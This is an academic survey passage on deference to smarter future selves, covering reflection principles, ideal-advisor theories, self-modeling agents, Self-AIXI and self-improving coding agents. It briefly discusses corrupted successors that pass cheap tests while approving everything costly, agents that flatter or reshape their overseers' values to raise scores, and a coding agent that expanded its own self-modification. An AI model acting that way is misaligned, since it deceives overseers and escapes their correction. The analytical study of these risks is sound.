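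The betting argument faces two objections. In the LSQ case, you lose money because your drugged self pays far too much for the ticket at the third step. Briggs concludes that the bets reveal self-doubt, and that suspecting your beliefs are or will be defective is different from having incoherent beliefs. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) goes further and argues that the loss isn't guaranteed. If we drop some dubious assumptions of infallibility, people who violate the principle are safe from a sure loss as long as they obey the laws of probability and update on evidence in the standard way.

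The argument may also fail for agents that don't fully know their own minds. *Reflection, Introspection, and Book* (Zollman and Dorst, 2024) describes an agent that is about to toss a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the agent will become certain of heads. If it lands tails, the agent will stay at 0.5. Its expected later credence in heads is therefore 0.75, though its present credence of 0.5 is correct. A program that searches for a proof could make the same mistake if it became certain when it found one but never lost confidence when it didn't. The remedy is to fix how such agents update, because raising their credence in advance would make their present opinions worse too.

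Zollman and Dorst find that whether a bookmaker can exploit such an agent depends on why it fails to update and how reliably it acts on its own credences. They also think a fair test should give the bookmaker the same limits as the agent, so he can't win just by knowing a logical fact the agent doesn't know.

### When deference is justified

Christensen's response was to reject the idea that a person's beliefs at different times have to fit together. If you believe something today and deny it tomorrow, that is no more contradictory than two people disagreeing. On this view, a later self gets no special authority from being you. Briggs thinks this gives up too much, because nobody could plan or draw conclusions over time without some agreement between earlier and later beliefs. Her repair keeps the principle but limits it to later selves that meet two conditions:

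- You are certain that the later self will update by conditionalization, which means that on learning E, its new credence in A will be your present credence in A on the supposition that E is true.
- You are certain that whatever it takes as evidence will be true.

Briggs proves that, given a few idealizing assumptions, you must then satisfy the reflection principle. The drug and the forgotten dinner both violate the conditions. The proof relies on the laws of probability, which assume logical omniscience, so it doesn't directly cover a self that has only thought for longer. However, Garrabrant and colleagues prove in *Logical Induction* that a reasoner who is uncertain about logical facts can, in the long run, trust its later credences in much the same way.

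Hardly anyone can be certain of both conditions, so Briggs adds a rule for the other cases:

P(A | P₊(A) = r) = r − Dᵣ.

Here Dᵣ is how far you expect the later credence r to exceed what the later self's evidence supports. If you expect r to be 0.1 too high, you subtract 0.1. Briggs points out that the rule follows from the probability laws alone, so nobody who accepts those laws can object to it. But this means you can't work out Dᵣ from the rule. You need some other source of information about how the later self goes wrong.

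Some people will dislike what this limit on deference implies. Luc Bovens describes a scientist at a small university who thinks she has strong evidence for a groundbreaking hypothesis, but knows that scientists like her usually come to doubt their discoveries within three months, for good reason. Briggs accepts that the scientist should lower her confidence now if she expects to receive true evidence and respond to it properly. This seems right for a bounded agent. If nine in ten designs that look safe after an hour fail the full analysis, the program shouldn't report that the next one is probably safe just because it hasn't found a fault yet.

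*A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, by Spohn (2023), likewise keeps van Fraassen's principle for favourable changes of opinion, such as learning, and adds a second principle. *Deference, respect and intensionality* argues that whether you should defer to someone can also depend on how you describe them. Suppose the bridge program could run for a thousand hours under any of ten reasonable settings, and would trust the result of each. It still shouldn't trust "whichever version ends up most confident of a pass", because that description picks out the version most likely to be too optimistic.

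Another difficulty is that a smarter self may not be sure how far to trust itself. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) calls an expert modest if it is less than certain that its own opinions are the expert ones. The reflection principle, which requires you to match the expert's credences on the supposition that it has them, fails for modest experts. If you suppose that the expert has a particular set of opinions, you have to be certain that it has them. A modest expert isn't certain of this, so you can't match its credence.

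Under a popular amendment, you adopt the credences the expert would have if it learned what its own credences were. Dorst and colleagues show that this is too weak. Suppose you give a bridge a 50 percent chance of being safe, and you know that your supposed expert will give it 20 percent if it is safe and 80 percent if it isn't. The expert is wrong either way, yet you still count as deferring to it under the amended principle. Your expected value for the expert's credence is 50 percent, the same as your own credence, so comparing the two wouldn't reveal the problem.

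Dorst and colleagues propose that you defer to an expert when, for any decision you might face, you would rather choose by its opinions than by your own. They prove that this is equivalent to a condition they call total trust. Write E(X) for your estimate of a quantity X, and Eₛ(X) for the expert's. The condition is:

E(X | Eₛ(X) ≥ t) ≥ t, for every quantity X and every number t.

For example, suppose the expert's estimate of the load a bridge can carry is at least 40 tonnes. Then your estimate should be at least 40 tonnes too.

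You can trust an expert in this sense even if its average opinion differs from yours. Suppose again that your credence that the bridge is safe is 0.5, but this time the smarter self's credence is 0.9 if the bridge is safe and 0.2 if it isn't. It is closer to the truth than you are in both cases, so you should be happy to let it decide. Your expected value for its credence is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. You have no reason to move to 0.55, because the gap arises only from the smarter self's uncertainty about its own opinions. The rule that your credence should match your expected later credence is therefore safe only when your later self is certain of its own opinions.

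Most real deference covers only some questions. Dorst and colleagues give the example of trusting a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last week's bananas. Similarly, the bridge program could defer to its thousand-hour version about stresses in the steel and ignore that version's opinion on whether the town needs a bridge.

### A smarter self that may be corrupted

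An improvement can go wrong, and the agent may not be able to tell from the answer whether it did. Suppose the bridge program gives probability 0.5 to the claim that a design meets the safety code, and then learns that an improved version of itself answers yes. If the improvement worked, the improved version is right 95 percent of the time, whether or not the design meets the code. But there is a 20 percent chance that the improvement corrupted the program, in which case it answers yes to everything.

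If the design meets the code, the probability of a yes is

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.96.

If it doesn't, the probability of a yes is

0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.24.

The probability that the design meets the code, given the yes, is therefore

(0.5 × 0.96) / (0.5 × 0.96 + 0.5 × 0.24) = 0.48 / 0.60 = 0.8.

So the program should move to 0.8, not 0.95. A yes also raises the probability of corruption from one fifth to one third, because a corrupted version always answers yes. The program should assign 0.5 if the version is corrupted, since the yes then carries no information, and 0.95 if it is not. The weighted average is again 0.8. In Briggs's formula, Dᵣ is 0.15.

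Briggs discusses an example from Patrick Maher with the same structure. You are 90 percent sure that your friend Persi, a magician, knows how a coin landed. If he doesn't know, he will guess. He is so persuasive that if he tells you it landed heads, you will become certain of it. His report has a 95 percent chance of being correct (90 percent from knowledge and 5 percent from lucky guesses), so your credence in heads, given that you will become certain of it, should be 0.95.

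If the improved version answers no, the program can still be 95 percent sure that the design fails, because a corrupted version never gives that answer.

This matters even if the program only estimates the answer and never runs the improved version. It should expect a yes with probability 0.6 and a no with probability 0.4. If it ignored possible corruption when interpreting those answers, its expected later credence would be 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59, and the reflection principle would require it to raise its credence from 0.5. But it has learned nothing about the bridge, and the extra 0.09 comes entirely from the chance of corruption. If it uses the corrected credence of 0.8 after a yes, the average returns to 0.5.

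The program would gain little from making the improved version smarter. If the uncorrupted version were right every time, a yes would still support a probability of only 0.83. Halving the risk of corruption to 10 percent while leaving the accuracy at 95 percent raises it to 0.87.

The program could also test for corruption by asking the improved version about a cardboard bridge. If it answers no, it can't be corrupted, and its later answers deserve the full 95 percent confidence. If it answers yes, the probability of corruption rises to 83 percent. But this test works only because the corruption in the example is crude. A corrupted version that answered honestly about cardboard but said yes to every expensive design would pass.

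Whether the program should build after a yes depends on the stakes. Suppose a safe bridge has a value of 1 and an unsafe one a value of −9. A version that believed its own 95 percent would build, expecting to gain 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5. At the correct 80 percent, building has an expected loss of 1. If an unsafe bridge had a value of −1, building would be worthwhile at either probability. The program therefore can't defer in the sense that Dorst and colleagues recommend, which covers every decision, but it can still use the answer after correcting it. The correction requires the 20 percent figure. The program can't get that figure by asking the improved version, which might report that it was fine whether or not it was.

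### What a smarter self would want

The calculation makes sense because the design either meets the code or doesn't. When an agent asks instead what it would want if it were smarter, it is less clear what the smarter self could be right or wrong about. Ideal-advisor theories in moral philosophy address this by defining what is good or right as what an improved judge would want or approve.

Roderick Firth gave an early version in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952). He held that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. The observer knows all the non-moral facts, can vividly imagine how everyone is affected, and is impartial, calm and consistent, but is otherwise a normal human being.

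In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton applied a similar idea to what is good for a particular person. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed version of Lonnie, Lonnie-Plus, would want him to drink clear fluids, so that is what is good for him. Railton asks what the improved self would want the actual person to want in his actual situation, rather than what it would want for itself, because the improved self may have quite different needs.

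Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) extends this to humanity, as a proposed goal for a superintelligent AI. The AI would estimate what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up farther together, and it would act where those wishes agreed. In a simple case, a person asks for box A because she wants a diamond, but she would want box B if she knew the diamond was there. Yudkowsky expected harder cases to involve three problems, which he called spread (the extrapolation is hard to predict), muddle (the wishes conflict with each other) and distance (the person as she is now would find the result hard to understand).

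David Sobel attacked theories of this type in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994). He argued that to compare two lives properly, an advisor would have to know what each is like from the inside. But some lives depend on not knowing the alternatives. An advisor who has lived in a modern city can't experience an Amish life as someone who has never known anything else. The advisor could forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end, but it is unclear why someone with that strange collection of memories would judge any of the lives well. Sobel also worried that a vastly improved self might see the actual person's life much as we would see surviving with severe brain damage, and conclude that the person would be better off dead.

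Connie Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) questions the authority of the advisor, a person's fully informed self. Taking in so much information would change a person's character as well as her knowledge. A timid person can't find out what a bold life feels like without becoming less timid. The advisor might be so different that the original person has no more reason to follow her wishes than a stranger's.

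Briggs gives an example of the same difficulty for beliefs. You are agnostic and are considering a university whose professors think people may choose what to believe. You expect that if you enrol, you will come to believe in God. You might see this as an education that makes you sensitive to new evidence, as a trap that ruins your standards, or as a mixture of the two. You should defer to your later self on the first view but not on the second. In Rosati's cases, too, the present person needs a view about which changes are improvements before the improved self's opinion can count.

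Defenders have replies to both critics. Railton's distinction between the advisor's own needs and the person's weakens Sobel's comparison with brain damage, since a good advisor would consider what the life is like for the person living it. Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson, in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (2013), argue that Yudkowsky's proposal may escape the objections because it is a method for finding out about values, not a definition of value. It therefore doesn't need one advisor who has lived every life. Borrowing an idea from Nick Bostrom, they suggest something like a parliament in which many advisors with different experiences bargain over the result. One reply to Rosati is to count only changes that the person would now accept as improvements, which seems to be the purpose of Yudkowsky's phrase about the people we wished we were.

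This last reply leaves open the order in which the changes happen. If someone discovers that two of her moral opinions conflict, she may keep whichever she thought about first and revise the other, and every later step then builds on that choice. For *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave professional philosophers and other people pairs of moral dilemmas in different orders. The order changed the philosophers' verdicts about as much as everyone else's, and it also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. The questionnaires were short, so they don't show that the effect would survive years of reflection, but they do suggest that training alone doesn't remove it.

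When two routes of reflection lead to different answers about whether a bridge will hold, at least one answer is wrong, and an agent can try to find out which. But if they lead the same person to different values, an ideal-advisor theory may have no further way to choose between them, because the advisor's wishes were supposed to settle the matter. One response is to predict that the differences will disappear. Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that fully rational people would converge in their desires about what to do in given circumstances, but nobody has been able to test this. Another response is to fix one route in advance, as Paul Christiano does when he defines the right answer as the outcome of a specified kind of deliberation.

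Yudkowsky proposes acting only where the extrapolations agree, and requiring less agreement to block an action than to take one. If a hundred reasonable routes all lead a person to oppose torture but divide evenly over whether she should have children, her extrapolated wishes give clear guidance about torture and none about children. This is cautious, but it may leave many of the questions on which people most want advice unanswered. Carlsmith, in his earlier essay *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021), doubts that the facts about idealized selves can settle everything, and thinks that at some point people have to choose for themselves which version of their reflection to follow. An agent that tries to forecast its own mature values may therefore find no single conclusion to forecast. It could then estimate at most how widely the conclusions vary and which of its present values survive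 on nearly every route.

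## Learning from experience how improvement changes results

An agent that has been improved before has a record of how those improvements turned out. If the bridge program's verdicts became more accurate each time the council gave it more memory, the program has some reason to expect more memory to help again, even though it can't work out what its next version would conclude. Hibbard designed an agent around this idea in 2014 because an agent with limited resources usually has to act before it could compute what it would conclude with more.

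The difficulty affects any agent that plans ahead. At each time step, Hibbard's basic agent takes an action, makes an observation and receives a utility between 0 and 1, which measures how well things are going. Write h for its history so far, ha for that history followed by action a, and hao for the same history with observation o added. The agent values its options with two equations:

v(h) = u(h) + γ · max v(ha)

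v(ha) = Σ ρ(o | ha) · v(hao)

Here u(h) is the utility of the history h, the maximum runs over the possible actions, and ρ(o | ha) is the probability of observing o after history h and action a. The discount factor γ is less than 1 and gives later utility less weight. Each value depends on the values one step later, so the number of sequences to consider grows quickly. With ten possible actions and ten possible observations, planning five steps ahead means considering ten billion sequences. A real agent can only approximate these values, and a faster machine would approximate them better. The agent therefore has a reason to acquire computing power, but it would need values it can't yet compute to work out what the extra power is worth.

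### How the self-modeling agent works

Hibbard's solution is for the agent to learn values from its history instead of planning. It first gives each past action a score. Suppose n steps of results have come in since the action, with utilities u₁, u₂ and so on up to uₙ. The score is

(u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + … + γⁿ⁻¹uₙ) / (1 − γⁿ).

The numerator adds up the utility that followed the action, with less weight on later steps. Dividing by the denominator scales the total up to allow for steps that haven't happened yet. If the utility is u at every step, the score is u / (1 − γ) however long ago the action was, which is the discounted total for an endless run of u.

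The agent then writes each score into its history next to the observation from that step. Call this expanded history h′. The agent looks for a short program that could have produced all of h′, choosing the program q that maximizes

P(h′ | q) · 2^(−|q|),

where P(h′ | q) is the probability that q would produce h′, and |q| is the length of q in bits. For example, suppose the record is 1, 0, 1. A program that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 each time gives this record a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. A program that outputs exactly 1, 0, 1 gives it a probability of 1, but if that program is four bits longer, the formula cuts its rating by a factor of 16, to 0.0625 on the same scale. The shorter program wins. If the same pattern appeared again and the longer program had predicted it, the shorter program's rating would fall to 0.016 and the longer one would win.

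Because the record includes the scores, the winning program has to account for them too. It might include a rule that scores go up after the agent gains memory. The agent uses the program to forecast the score of each action it could take now:

v(a) = Σ r · P(the score of a is r | h′, a).

The agent takes the action with the highest forecast. It looks only one action ahead and assumes nothing about its future form, because the scores already reflect whatever its later versions did. This avoids the problem the tiling agents faced, where a parent had to establish in advance that its successor would behave well.

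Benja Fallenstein put the idea more simply in a message that Hibbard (2015) quoted in his reply. Suppose your average score has risen significantly every time you upgraded your hardware. A model of the world can learn this pattern and predict that more hardware will raise your score again, even if the model is far too small to simulate the real you.

Hibbard's example is chess, where Diogo Ferreira found an approximate relationship between how many moves ahead a program searches and its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. If a program were rated 2000 when it searched 8 moves deep, 2100 at 10 and 2200 at 12, it could forecast a rating of about 2300 at 14 before anyone built that version. A lead of 100 Elo points means winning about 64 percent of the available points, so the program could predict roughly how well its improved self would score against it without knowing any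 of that self's moves.

An agent that has never been upgraded may still be able to learn from other agents' upgrades. *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* (Hibbard, 2015) points out that the preference for short programs favours a single explanation that covers both the agent's own improvements and those it has observed in other agents. If the bridge program sees a similar program in the next town get more memory and make fewer errors, one short rule about memory can cover both programs.

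Hibbard argues that an agent with a limited history and limited resources will learn only an approximate model of itself, so it never has to contain a complete copy of itself. This is his reply to the worry that the self-model is circular, because the agent is modelling a world that contains the agent and its model. A more serious problem is that the search for the best program, though finite, takes resources that grow exponentially with the length of the history. A real agent would need a way to learn that takes less computation, and how well it forecasts the value of extra computing power will depend on the power it has now. Hibbard compares his design to DeepMind's Atari player, a program that learned to estimate the value of its moves from experience with the games.

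### An upgrade that pays off late

Hibbard's scoring formula can undervalue an upgrade that lowers utility at first. Suppose γ is 0.9 and each step is a week. The bridge program's current work has a utility of 0.5 a week, so continuing it indefinitely is worth 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. An upgrade would put the program out of service for two weeks, with a utility of 0, and then raise its utility to 0.8 a week. Upgrading is worth 0.9² × 0.8 / 0.1 = 6.48, so the program should upgrade.

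Now suppose the program made exactly this upgrade once before and uses the formula to score it. The score depends on how many weeks of results it has:

| Weeks of results | Score of the upgrade | Score of carrying on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | 2.39 | 5 |
| 4 | 3.58 | 5 |
| 5 | 4.29 | 5 |
| 6 | 4.76 | 5 |
| 7 | 5.09 | 5 |
| 10 | 5.67 | 5 |
| 20 | 6.27 | 5 |

After three weeks, for example, the discounted total is 0.81 × 0.8 = 0.648, and dividing by 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271 gives 2.39. The upgrade looks worse than the old routine for six weeks and overtakes it in the seventh.

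The error comes from the division, which amounts to assuming that future weeks will be as good, on average, as the weeks already seen. The first weeks of an investment are usually its worst, so the formula undervalues it at first. It also overvalues actions that do well early and badly later. Suppose the program skips its routine checks, which gives it a utility of 0.8 a week for two weeks and then 0.3 a week from then on as the errors come to light. Skipping the checks is worth only 3.95, but its score starts at 8 and doesn't drop below 5 until the seventh week.

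The agent recalculates its scores at every step, so these errors shrink as an action gets older. It could ignore any score based on less than, say, 20 weeks of results, but it would then lose its evidence about the latest upgrades, which are probably the most similar to the next one. A good learned model might do better by using the tendency of upgrades' scores to rise with age to forecast the mature score. Hibbard's equations allow this but don't specify how many steps of results the forecast score should cover.

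### Whether the next upgrade will be like the last

Accurate scores for past upgrades help predict the effect of the next upgrade only if it works in a similar way. Suppose the bridge program has doubled its memory three times, and each time its accuracy rose because it could use a finer model of the structure. If the finest useful model now fits in memory, a fourth doubling won't improve accuracy. The program can't predict this from the record unless it has also learned why the earlier upgrades helped. A new kind of improvement, such as an algorithm that accounts for metal fatigue, may have no precedent in the record.

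The record can also mislead when other improvements coincide with the upgrades. If the council buys both hardware and better soil surveys in years when it has plenty of money, the program's accuracy will rise after each hardware purchase even if the hardware contributes nothing. With only three or four upgrades to learn from, the program would struggle to separate the two causes. This would be easier if it could switch the extra memory on and off for different designs, as a chess program can play test games at several search depths.

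The program's scores also have to measure the right thing. If its utility is how satisfied the council is, an upgrade that makes its reports more flattering may score as well as one that makes them more accurate. Hibbard addresses an extreme case, in which an agent raises its scores by changing the people whose values determine them. For each past action, his agent evaluates the same later events twice, once by the values people held just before the action and once by the values they held afterwards. If the second total is higher, the action made people easier to please, so the agent scores the action 0. The strictest version of the rule assigns a 0 if the second total is higher at any later time, while looser versions use the average or the trend.

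This rule punishes past actions, so it prevents similar ones in future only if the agent generalizes correctly. Hibbard finds it hard to imagine a proof that the agent will, but thinks it may be possible to estimate the probability. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard 2015) likewise recommends estimating and minimizing the chance of failure where proof is too difficult. An estimate is a weaker guarantee than the Gödel machine's proof, but it doesn't require the agent to prove anything about its successors.

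The self-modeling agent forecasts how well an improved version would do, which is often not what someone wants to know. The bridge program might predict that its next version will judge 95 percent of designs correctly instead of 90 percent. That would help the council decide whether to pay for the upgrade, but the council still wouldn't know whether this particular bridge would pass.

### Predicting one's own choices

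To forecast a particular conclusion, an agent has to predict what it would choose after thinking longer. Some game-playing programs already learn to do this. MuZero, a DeepMind system, chooses moves by searching through possible continuations. It also trains a fast neural network to predict which moves this slower search will favour, and uses its predictions to guide later searches. The network's prediction before any search is therefore an estimate of what the program would conclude after searching. The bridge program could do something similar by running the full analysis on a few hundred designs and learning to predict the verdicts from the first hour of work on each.

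MuZero's designers had little theory about when this kind of self-prediction leads to the best possible choices. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) provides some for an idealized agent called Self-AIXI. AIXI, the ideal agent with unlimited computing power, learns about its environment but chooses each action by searching through every possible future, and it repeats the whole search after each observation. Self-AIXI replaces most of this search with a prediction of its own behaviour.

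Self-AIXI holds two separate sets of beliefs. One is a weighted mixture of possible environments, ξ, which it updates on what it observes. The other is a weighted mixture of possible policies, ζ, which it updates on its own actions. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, so ζ is the agent's estimate of which rule it follows. Suppose the bridge program assigns equal probability to being careful, which means checking the joints first 90 percent of the time, and being hasty, which means checking them first 10 percent of the time. If it checks the joints first on two designs in a row, the probability it assigns to being careful rises to 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01), or about 99 percent. The probability it assigns to checking the joints first on the next design is then about 89 percent.

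The agent's choice is

the action a that maximizes Q(h, a),

where Q(h, a) is the discounted reward it expects if it takes a now and then behaves as ζ predicts, in an environment that behaves as ξ predicts. It optimizes only the current action. But that action is usually a little better than the one ζ predicted, and it becomes part of the history. So ζ learns to predict the better behaviour, the agent improves on that in turn, and the small gains build up.

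Suppose, for example, that an agent can take a safe option worth 0.6 or move on to a second choice between 1 and 0. If ζ assigns equal probability to each option in the second choice, moving on looks worth 0.5, so the agent takes the safe option. Once ζ has learned that the agent picks the 1 in such situations 90 percent of the time, moving on looks worth 0.9, so the agent moves on. It then behaves as if it had planned two steps ahead, even though it optimizes only one step at a time.

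Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI eventually does as well as AIXI, on average over the histories that Self-AIXI itself produces. Write V* for the best value obtainable from the current position, judged by ξ, and V for the value of Self-AIXI's policy. Then

E[V* − V] → 0 as time goes on.

The proof has two main steps. As ζ gets better at predicting the agent, choosing the best current action adds less and less to the predicted value. A lemma then turns this into a limit on the total shortfall. If the expected gain from optimizing one step is less than β, the expected shortfall V* − V is less than

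β / (1 − γ(1 + α)).

For example, when γ = 0.9 and α = 0.05, the shortfall is less than about 18 times β, so it approaches zero as β does.

The number α comes from an assumption about actions the agent doesn't take. After each possible next action, the policy may fall short of the best possible value. The assumption is that the largest of these shortfalls is, on average, at most 1 + α times the shortfall after the action the agent takes, where 1 + α is less than 1/γ. When γ is 0.9, the largest shortfall can average only about 11 percent more than the shortfall after the action taken. The paper calls such a policy "sensible off-policy" and conjectures that Self-AIXI's policy qualifies except in some exotic cases.

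Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, objects that this assumption is "inscrutable and essentially assumes the conclusion". In his example, an agent wants to get from one island to another. It swims very well, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. If the agent plans, it will obviously jump in and swim. If it instead predicts its own behaviour, it may be unsure that it would swim, so it stays on the shore and never finds out. Likewise, in the two-stage choice, an agent that always takes the safe option never sees what it would do at the second choice, so it never gets the evidence to correct its estimate of even odds.

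This is a serious problem for estimating a smarter self, because the agent learns most about the versions of itself that it often becomes. It may stay wrong about versions it avoids because it underrates them. If the bridge program doubts that it would use a long calculation well, it may never run one and so never correct the doubt.

The proof also assumes that Self-AIXI's own policy is one of the policies in its mixture. Otherwise ζ might never learn to predict it. This condition is hard to guarantee, because the policy depends on the mixture, so adding the policy to the mixture can change the policy. The 2023 paper gives no example of a mixture that meets the condition.

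Self-prediction has an advantage over full planning because it doesn't assume that the agent will carry out its plans. Wyeth describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms can corrupt its program and make it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, planning each time to behave properly. An agent that predicts its own actions can learn that it behaves badly there and stay out. Wyeth sees a trade-off between this realism and the self-trust that the swimmer needs. He tried to prove that an agent will be nearly optimal if it is confident enough that it will keep choosing well, but he has since marked the proof as broken. The gap is again that the agent can underestimate the value of actions it doesn't take.

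Like AIXI, Self-AIXI is uncomputable, so no real machine can run it. Catt and colleagues tested a simplified Self-AIXI against a simplified AIXI in five small environments. The simplified Self-AIXI did better in three and equally well in two. This is encouraging, but the theorem doesn't cover the simplified versions. Wyeth doubts that theories based on AIXI can deal directly with limited computing power, because an agent as powerful as AIXI never needs a calculator or has to decide what to think about.

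### Agents that are part of what they predict

Self-AIXI learns about its policy only from its actions and about its environment only from its observations, so its beliefs about one never affect its beliefs about the other. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) removes this separation. Its agents hold a single mixture of possible universes, each of which describes the agent and its surroundings together. Every action and observation updates the whole mixture, so the agent's own behaviour can be evidence about the world.

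This matters when the world contains similar agents. If the bridge program knows that a neighbouring town runs a copy of it, it can predict the copy's verdicts from its own habits, and its own verdicts from the copy's record. The copy might already have the upgrade the program is considering. Hibbard's agent could also learn from others in this way, but Meulemans and colleagues derive the effect from the preference for simple explanations. A universe that contains two copies of one program takes less code to describe than a universe with two unrelated programs, so it starts with a higher probability.

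Treating one's own actions as evidence is risky. Suppose most bridges the program has passed turned out to be safe. Passing a bridge is then evidence that it is safe, so an agent that chooses whichever action would be the best news might pass a bridge for that reason. The problem disappears if the agent's history includes everything its earlier verdicts depended on, because the pass then adds no information. But a bounded agent may not keep such a complete record.

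Like Self-AIXI, their simplest agent optimizes one action and uses its self-model for everything after that. They also define agents that plan k steps ahead before using the self-model. At first, such an agent plans k steps. Once its self-model has learned to predict k-step planning, planning k steps before using it has the effect of planning 2k steps, then 3k, and so on. If each round worked perfectly, an agent that could search only five moves deep would choose as if it searched ten, then fifteen. Under further assumptions, the agent's behaviour approaches that of a planner with no limit on how far it looks ahead. In practice, errors in the self-model could build up from round to round.

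The predictions become accurate if the mixture gives some probability to the true universe, including the agent as it really is. The work on Self-AIXI left open whether this condition can be met. Meulemans and colleagues show how to meet it with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will probably output, even programs that consult the same device. They also construct an alternative, and report that Wyeth and others solved the problem for Self-AIXI with reflective oracles at about the same time. The condition is therefore consistent, but these constructions don't give a bounded agent a practical way to meet it.

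### Judging a program by its descendants

Wang and colleagues study self-improving coding agents, which are language models with tools for editing files and running commands. Each agent can rewrite its own code to produce a child, and the children can produce children of their own, so the search grows a family tree. The search repeatedly chooses which agent to modify next and returns a single agent when the budget runs out.

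Their method, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, judges an agent by its clade, the biologist Julian Huxley's term for an ancestor and all its descendants. In the simplest case, the measure of an agent's potential is

CMP(a) = E[the score of the best agent in a's clade when the search ends].

Wang and colleagues prove that an agent with exact knowledge of clade-metaproductivity (CMP) could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The proof makes some simplifying assumptions: only the final agent's score matters, tests can be repeated without affecting each other, finding proofs uses no resources, and every modification uses the same amount. Schmidhuber's original machine had to account for the time it spent searching for proofs, and it ran only once.

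Nobody knows the exact CMP in advance, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates it as the share of all tests that the clade has passed so far. Suppose agent A passes 4 tests out of 10, and its two children pass 9 and 14 out of 20. The clade has passed 27 out of 50, or 54 percent. Agent B passes 6 out of 10, but its children pass only 5 and 6 out of 20, so its clade is at 34 percent. A search guided by the agents' own scores would pick B, whereas the Huxley-Gödel Machine would usually pick A. Its choices are partly random, so that it still sometimes picks clades with few tests. It also limits how fast the tree grows, so that 800 tests allow about 55 agents.

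The experiments compared this method with two earlier ones, the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) and the Darwin Gödel Machine, which both judge an agent's potential by its own test score. The experiments used 60 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults to repair, and another set of programming problems, Polyglot. Each method had 800 tests. The starting agent solved 40 percent of the SWE-bench problems and 20.3 percent of the Polyglot ones. After each search, the researchers calculated how closely the method's estimate of each agent's potential correlated with the best average score among that agent's descendants. The weighted correlations give more influence to estimates based on more tests.

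| Method | Benchmark | Weighted correlation | Unweighted correlation | Final agent's score | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | SWE-bench | 0.444 | 0.444 | 50.0% | did not finish |
| Darwin Gödel | SWE-bench | 0.285 | 0.406 | 53.3% | 1,231 |
| Huxley-Gödel | SWE-bench | 0.778 | 0.512 | 56.7% | 517 |
| SICA | Polyglot | 0.274 | 0.274 | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel | Polyglot | 0.383 | 0.357 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
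| Huxley-Gödel | Polyglot | 0.626 | 0.873 | 30.5% | 347 |

The two earlier methods judge an agent by its own score. Their highest correlation with what the agent's descendants achieve is 0.444, which accounts for only about a fifth of the variation. The clade estimate has a higher correlation in every column, but on SWE-bench its unweighted correlation of 0.512 is only slightly higher than SICA's.

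The clade estimate also has an advantage in this comparison because it uses tests of an agent's other descendants, while the earlier methods use only tests of the agent itself. To avoid predicting the best descendant from its own results, Wang and colleagues left out the branch that contained it, which they could identify only after the search had finished. So the correlations mostly show that an agent's descendants tend to resemble each other, not how well anyone could have forecast their scores before building them.

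The Huxley-Gödel Machine solved 34 of 60 SWE-bench problems (56.7 percent), only two more than the Darwin Gödel Machine (53.3 percent). Its saving in computing time was much larger, though part of that came from running tests and modifications in parallel, without waiting for each other.

A longer search with 8,000 tests on all 500 SWE-bench Verified problems raised the score from 53.2 to 61.4 percent. Wang and colleagues then tried the resulting agent on 207 problems from a related benchmark that the search hadn't used. It solved 40.1 percent, compared with 34.8 percent for the agent the search started with, so the improvement wasn't just from fitting the test. SWE-agent, a leading system designed by people, solved one problem fewer, or 39.6 percent, with the same language model. It therefore seems fair to say that the search matched human design on these benchmarks in late 2025, but not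 that it did better.

New agents often looked better than they were. Easy problems finish sooner than hard ones, so an agent's first results came mostly from easy problems. Many agents passed their first ten tests and then did much worse, and the effect faded only after about 50 tests. The newest version is also the hardest to judge with Hibbard's formula, which makes a recent upgrade look too weak because its drawbacks come before its benefits.

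Self-modification can also change how improvement works. One agent in the experiments rewrote itself to run several rounds of self-modification whenever it was told to run one, so a forecast based on how much its ancestors gained from each instruction would no longer apply.

When an agent has no descendants yet, its clade contains only itself, so the estimate is just its own test score, which predicts its potential poorly. Hibbard's agent could forecast its next upgrade before making it, if earlier upgrades were similar enough. The Huxley-Gödel Machine saves effort by abandoning weak branches early, but it has to build and run improved versions to find out what they can do.

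## Considered judgement: predicting the outcome of long deliberation

MuZero learns to predict the results of its own slower search, and Paul Christiano proposed doing something similar with a person. A predictor learns from the answers the person gives after days of deliberation, and then gives such answers quickly. The person also consults the predictor while deliberating, just as MuZero's search uses its fast predictions. The predictor then learns from answers the person reached with its help, and its own answers could become better than any the person could work out alone.

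### The definition

Christiano calls the answers he is aiming for considered judgement, and defines it in Arbital's *Implementing our considered judgment*. A person receives a question Q as a file on a computer and has a few days to write an answer. They can reason, write programs, run experiments and talk to friends. They can also put questions to an oracle J, a function that answers immediately. Write R[Q J] for the answer the person gives to Q with access to J, and R[J] for the function that gives this answer to every question. J is the person's considered judgement if

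J = R[J].

This means the oracle already answers every question the way the person would after days of work with the oracle's help, so further reflection wouldn't change the answers.

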